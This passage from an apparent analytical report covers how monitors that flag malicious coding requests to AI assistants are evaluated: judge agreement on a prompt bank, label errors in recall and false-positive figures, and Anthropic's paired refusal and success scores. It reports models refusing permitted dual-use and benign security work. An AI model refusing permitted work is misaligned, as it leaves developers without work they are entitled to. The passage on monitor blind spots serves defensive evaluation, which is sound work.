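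Kappa becomes misleading when nearly every prompt gets the same label. On the 160 prompts from RedCode, a collection for coding agents, at least four judges always chose CODE, yet kappa was −0.08 because the observed agreement of 85% was slightly below the 86% expected by chance. Young and Moody recommend also reporting the observed agreement in such cases.

Reviewers of real traffic would face the same problem, because nearly every task is permitted. Suppose two reviewers each mark five of 1,000 tasks as disallowed, with no task marked by both. They agree on the other 990 tasks, or 99%, but on no violations. A provider that reported only the 99% would make its labels look far more reliable than they are. It should also report how often the reviewers agreed on the tasks that at least one of them marked as disallowed.

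High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Removing Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, the judge that disagreed most with the others, would raise kappa to 0.832, but Young and Moody couldn't check whether it would make the labels more accurate because they had no human labels to compare them with. Human labels would have limits too. In a study of conversational safety that Young and Moody cite, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human's.

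Young and Moody's strongest evidence comes from changing the judges. Five commercial models judged the original bank, and five models that were free or cheap to run judged the expanded one. The two panels agreed on 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts they shared. Young and Moody write that the panels had no judge in common, but both lists include Qwen3-Coder-Next, and the new panel's GLM-5.1 is a later version of the old panel's GLM-5. The agreement is still impressive, but the panels were less independent than claimed.

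It is also unclear how many prompts the original panel left undecided. Young and Moody first reported none but later counted 98. Two of the original judges returned no usable label in 98 cases, which may explain the difference. The original kappa of 0.876 excludes the 645 prompts missing at least one label, about a fifth of the total.

### What the judges didn't check

The judges decided only whether a prompt asked for code, not whether the code was malicious or a usage policy forbade it. Their instructions described every code request as a request for "weapons", because Young and Moody assumed that the prompts in the original collections were malicious. The labels are useful for separating two kinds of request that models treat differently. In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused requests for knowledge more often than requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage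 points. But the kappa of 0.767 measures only agreement on these labels, so a monitor's developers can't use it to determine how many of the prompts their monitor should flag.

The prompts from Scam2Prompt have no stated malicious purpose, but they led models to write code containing links to scam sites. An honest developer could send the same prompt and become a victim of the scam. So a monitor that looks for misuse by users should usually let the request through, even though a monitor that checks the code should flag the link.

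Scam2Prompt supplies 971 of the bank's 4,748 CODE prompts. If honest developers could have written all 971, a monitor would be right to pass them. But if it passed them and flagged every other CODE prompt, anyone who treated the whole CODE set as disallowed would measure its recall at only 80%.

Other prompts are ambiguous in themselves. One asks for a way to obscure what a program does. Malware authors do this, but so do companies that want to protect commercial software from copying. The judges split three to two over whether the prompt was a request for knowledge or code, but that vote doesn't settle whether the task is disallowed.

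### How wrong labels change an error rate

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 tasks labelled permitted, and a monitor flags ten of them. Its measured false-positive rate is 1%. Reviewers then examine the ten and find that five should have been labelled disallowed. The monitor wrongly flagged only five of the 995 remaining permitted tasks, so its corrected false-positive rate is about 0.5%.

Checking only the flagged tasks favours the monitor, because reviewers may find that some false alarms were correct flags but can't find any misses. Suppose the 990 unflagged tasks contain another five disallowed ones. Correcting their labels hardly changes the false-positive rate, but it lowers recall. If the monitor also flagged 90 of 100 tasks originally labelled disallowed, its measured recall was 90%. After reviewers correct these five labels and the five wrong ones among the flagged tasks, its recall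 is 95 out of 110, or 86%. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

Wrong labels also limit the lowest false-positive rate a test can confirm. If 0.5% of the tasks labelled permitted are actually disallowed, a perfect monitor flags them all and appears to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In the earlier example of 100 disallowed tasks in a million, a monitor needed a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for half its flags to be correct. A test set with this many wrong labels couldn't show that any monitor had reached that rate, however many tasks it contained.

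Some disputes have no correct answer, and reporting a range is then more honest than reporting a single figure. If reviewers agree that four of the ten flags were wrong and three were right, but can't agree on the other three, the false-positive rate lies between about 0.4% and 0.7%.

A provider's definition of an error can also change the result. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If the benign uses in the safety margin count as intended blocks, Anthropic could widen that margin and report fewer false positives while blocking developers more often.

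### Paired scores for Claude Code

Anthropic tests its models in Claude Code and reports both the share of malicious tasks they refuse and their success rate on permitted tasks, which include dual-use and benign work. These scores also show when a model refuses too much, which OpenAI's golden set of malware prompts does not.

The September 2026 results for Claude Opus 5.5 show the trade-off. Anthropic reports that, of the models compared, it helped with dual-use and benign security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often. These results may not apply to Anthropic's latest models, since its *Announcements* page lists two newer ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

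*Claude Code*, a page from an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the April 2026 model refused 96.72% of malicious tasks, compared with 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6, but succeeded on 92.75% of dual-use and benign tasks, compared with 97.47% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off for Sonnet 5, which refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more work that it should accept.

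Which result is better depends on how common malicious tasks are. Suppose a company's developers send 1,000 security tasks like those in the test, ten of them malicious. At the published rates, Mythos Preview would refuse one or two more malicious tasks than Sonnet 4.6 but fail on about 47 more permitted ones. The extra failures might be worth accepting if the malicious tasks could cause enormous damage, but a single score for refusals would not show those failures.

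The second score also combines results for two groups of users. If half the permitted tasks were dual-use and half benign, a success rate of 92.75% could mean that the model failed on 7.25% of each, or that it completed every benign task and failed on 14.5% of the dual-use ones. Ordinary developers would see failures only in the first case, while security professionals would see twice as many in the second.

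Scores from different system cards aren't always comparable either. *Section 8*, another page of the outside summary, mentions new ransomware-creation tasks that earlier models had failed. Adding such tasks can lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic also reminded some models, including Sonnet 4.6, to consider whether files were malicious, but tested Mythos Preview without the reminder because it made no difference.

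### What the scores reveal about monitors

These scores measure the assistant. Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the scores don't show how often a monitor would have flagged the same tasks.

A provider could still use this method to test its monitor, running the same malicious tasks through it to measure recall and the same benign tasks to measure the false-positive rate. For dual-use tasks, it would first have to decide which ones its policy permits and for whom.

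A provider should also test the assistant and the monitor together, because permitted work has to get past both. If an assistant succeeds on 92.75% of permitted tasks and a monitor wrongly blocks 2% of those, users complete only about 91% of permitted tasks. Opus 5.5 refuses few malicious tasks, so its classifiers have to catch more of them, and Anthropic has temporarily set those classifiers to block more.

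Testing whether a monitor wrongly flags permitted work requires realistic examples of that work, and public collections contain few. CyberSecEval 2 measures how often models refuse harmless security requests that resemble attacks, and JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign one. MOCHA, a collection that includes decomposition attacks, uses ordinary programming exercises to check that training a model to refuse more doesn't make it worse at coding. Such exercises are a weak test of false positives because tasks like sorting a list are unlikely to be mistaken for attacks.

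### Whether any public set covers a dark web marketplace

The public collections cover malware and intrusion well. Young and Moody merged the collections' categories into 22 and found that six appeared in at least seven collections: trojans and backdoors, data theft, network attacks, spyware, ransomware and cryptominers, and phishing. Coverage was much thinner for attacks on firmware, hardware, embedded devices and the software supply chain. The counts are approximate because some collections don't publish a breakdown, and for those Young and Moody assumed that the prompts were spread evenly across categories.

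None of the categories they discuss covers illicit marketplaces. Such a test could still exist, because they included only collections that test refusal of malicious software, which a drug marketplace needn't contain. AdvBench and JailbreakBench cover a wider range of harms and may include requests about illegal goods, but the judges classed most AdvBench prompts as requests for knowledge rather than code. The Purdue test set, which hides the purpose of its requests, covers only cybersecurity.

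The four undecided prompts in the expanded bank ask for games or apps that promote harm, such as a video game that rewards violence against minorities. Like a drug marketplace, such a program is objectionable because of its purpose. The judges could not agree on whether these prompts asked for code.

A provider could therefore use the public sets to test a malware monitor like the one OpenAI described for Codex in 2025. A good score would be very weak evidence about OpenAI's disallowed task monitor, because the only example OpenAI gave for that monitor was a website that sells illegal drugs. Results on drugs can also differ from results on other harms. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Those requests were not specifically about coding, so the result doesn't show whether the model would build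 a drug marketplace.

A proper marketplace test would include lawful projects with similar features, such as the newspaper's onion site and the criminologist's crawler. The labellers would need the usage policy and the whole project, because a request alone can be impossible to label. For example, no single label for the earlier request for an anonymous shop with escrow would be right for both the 950 lawful users and the 50 drug sellers.
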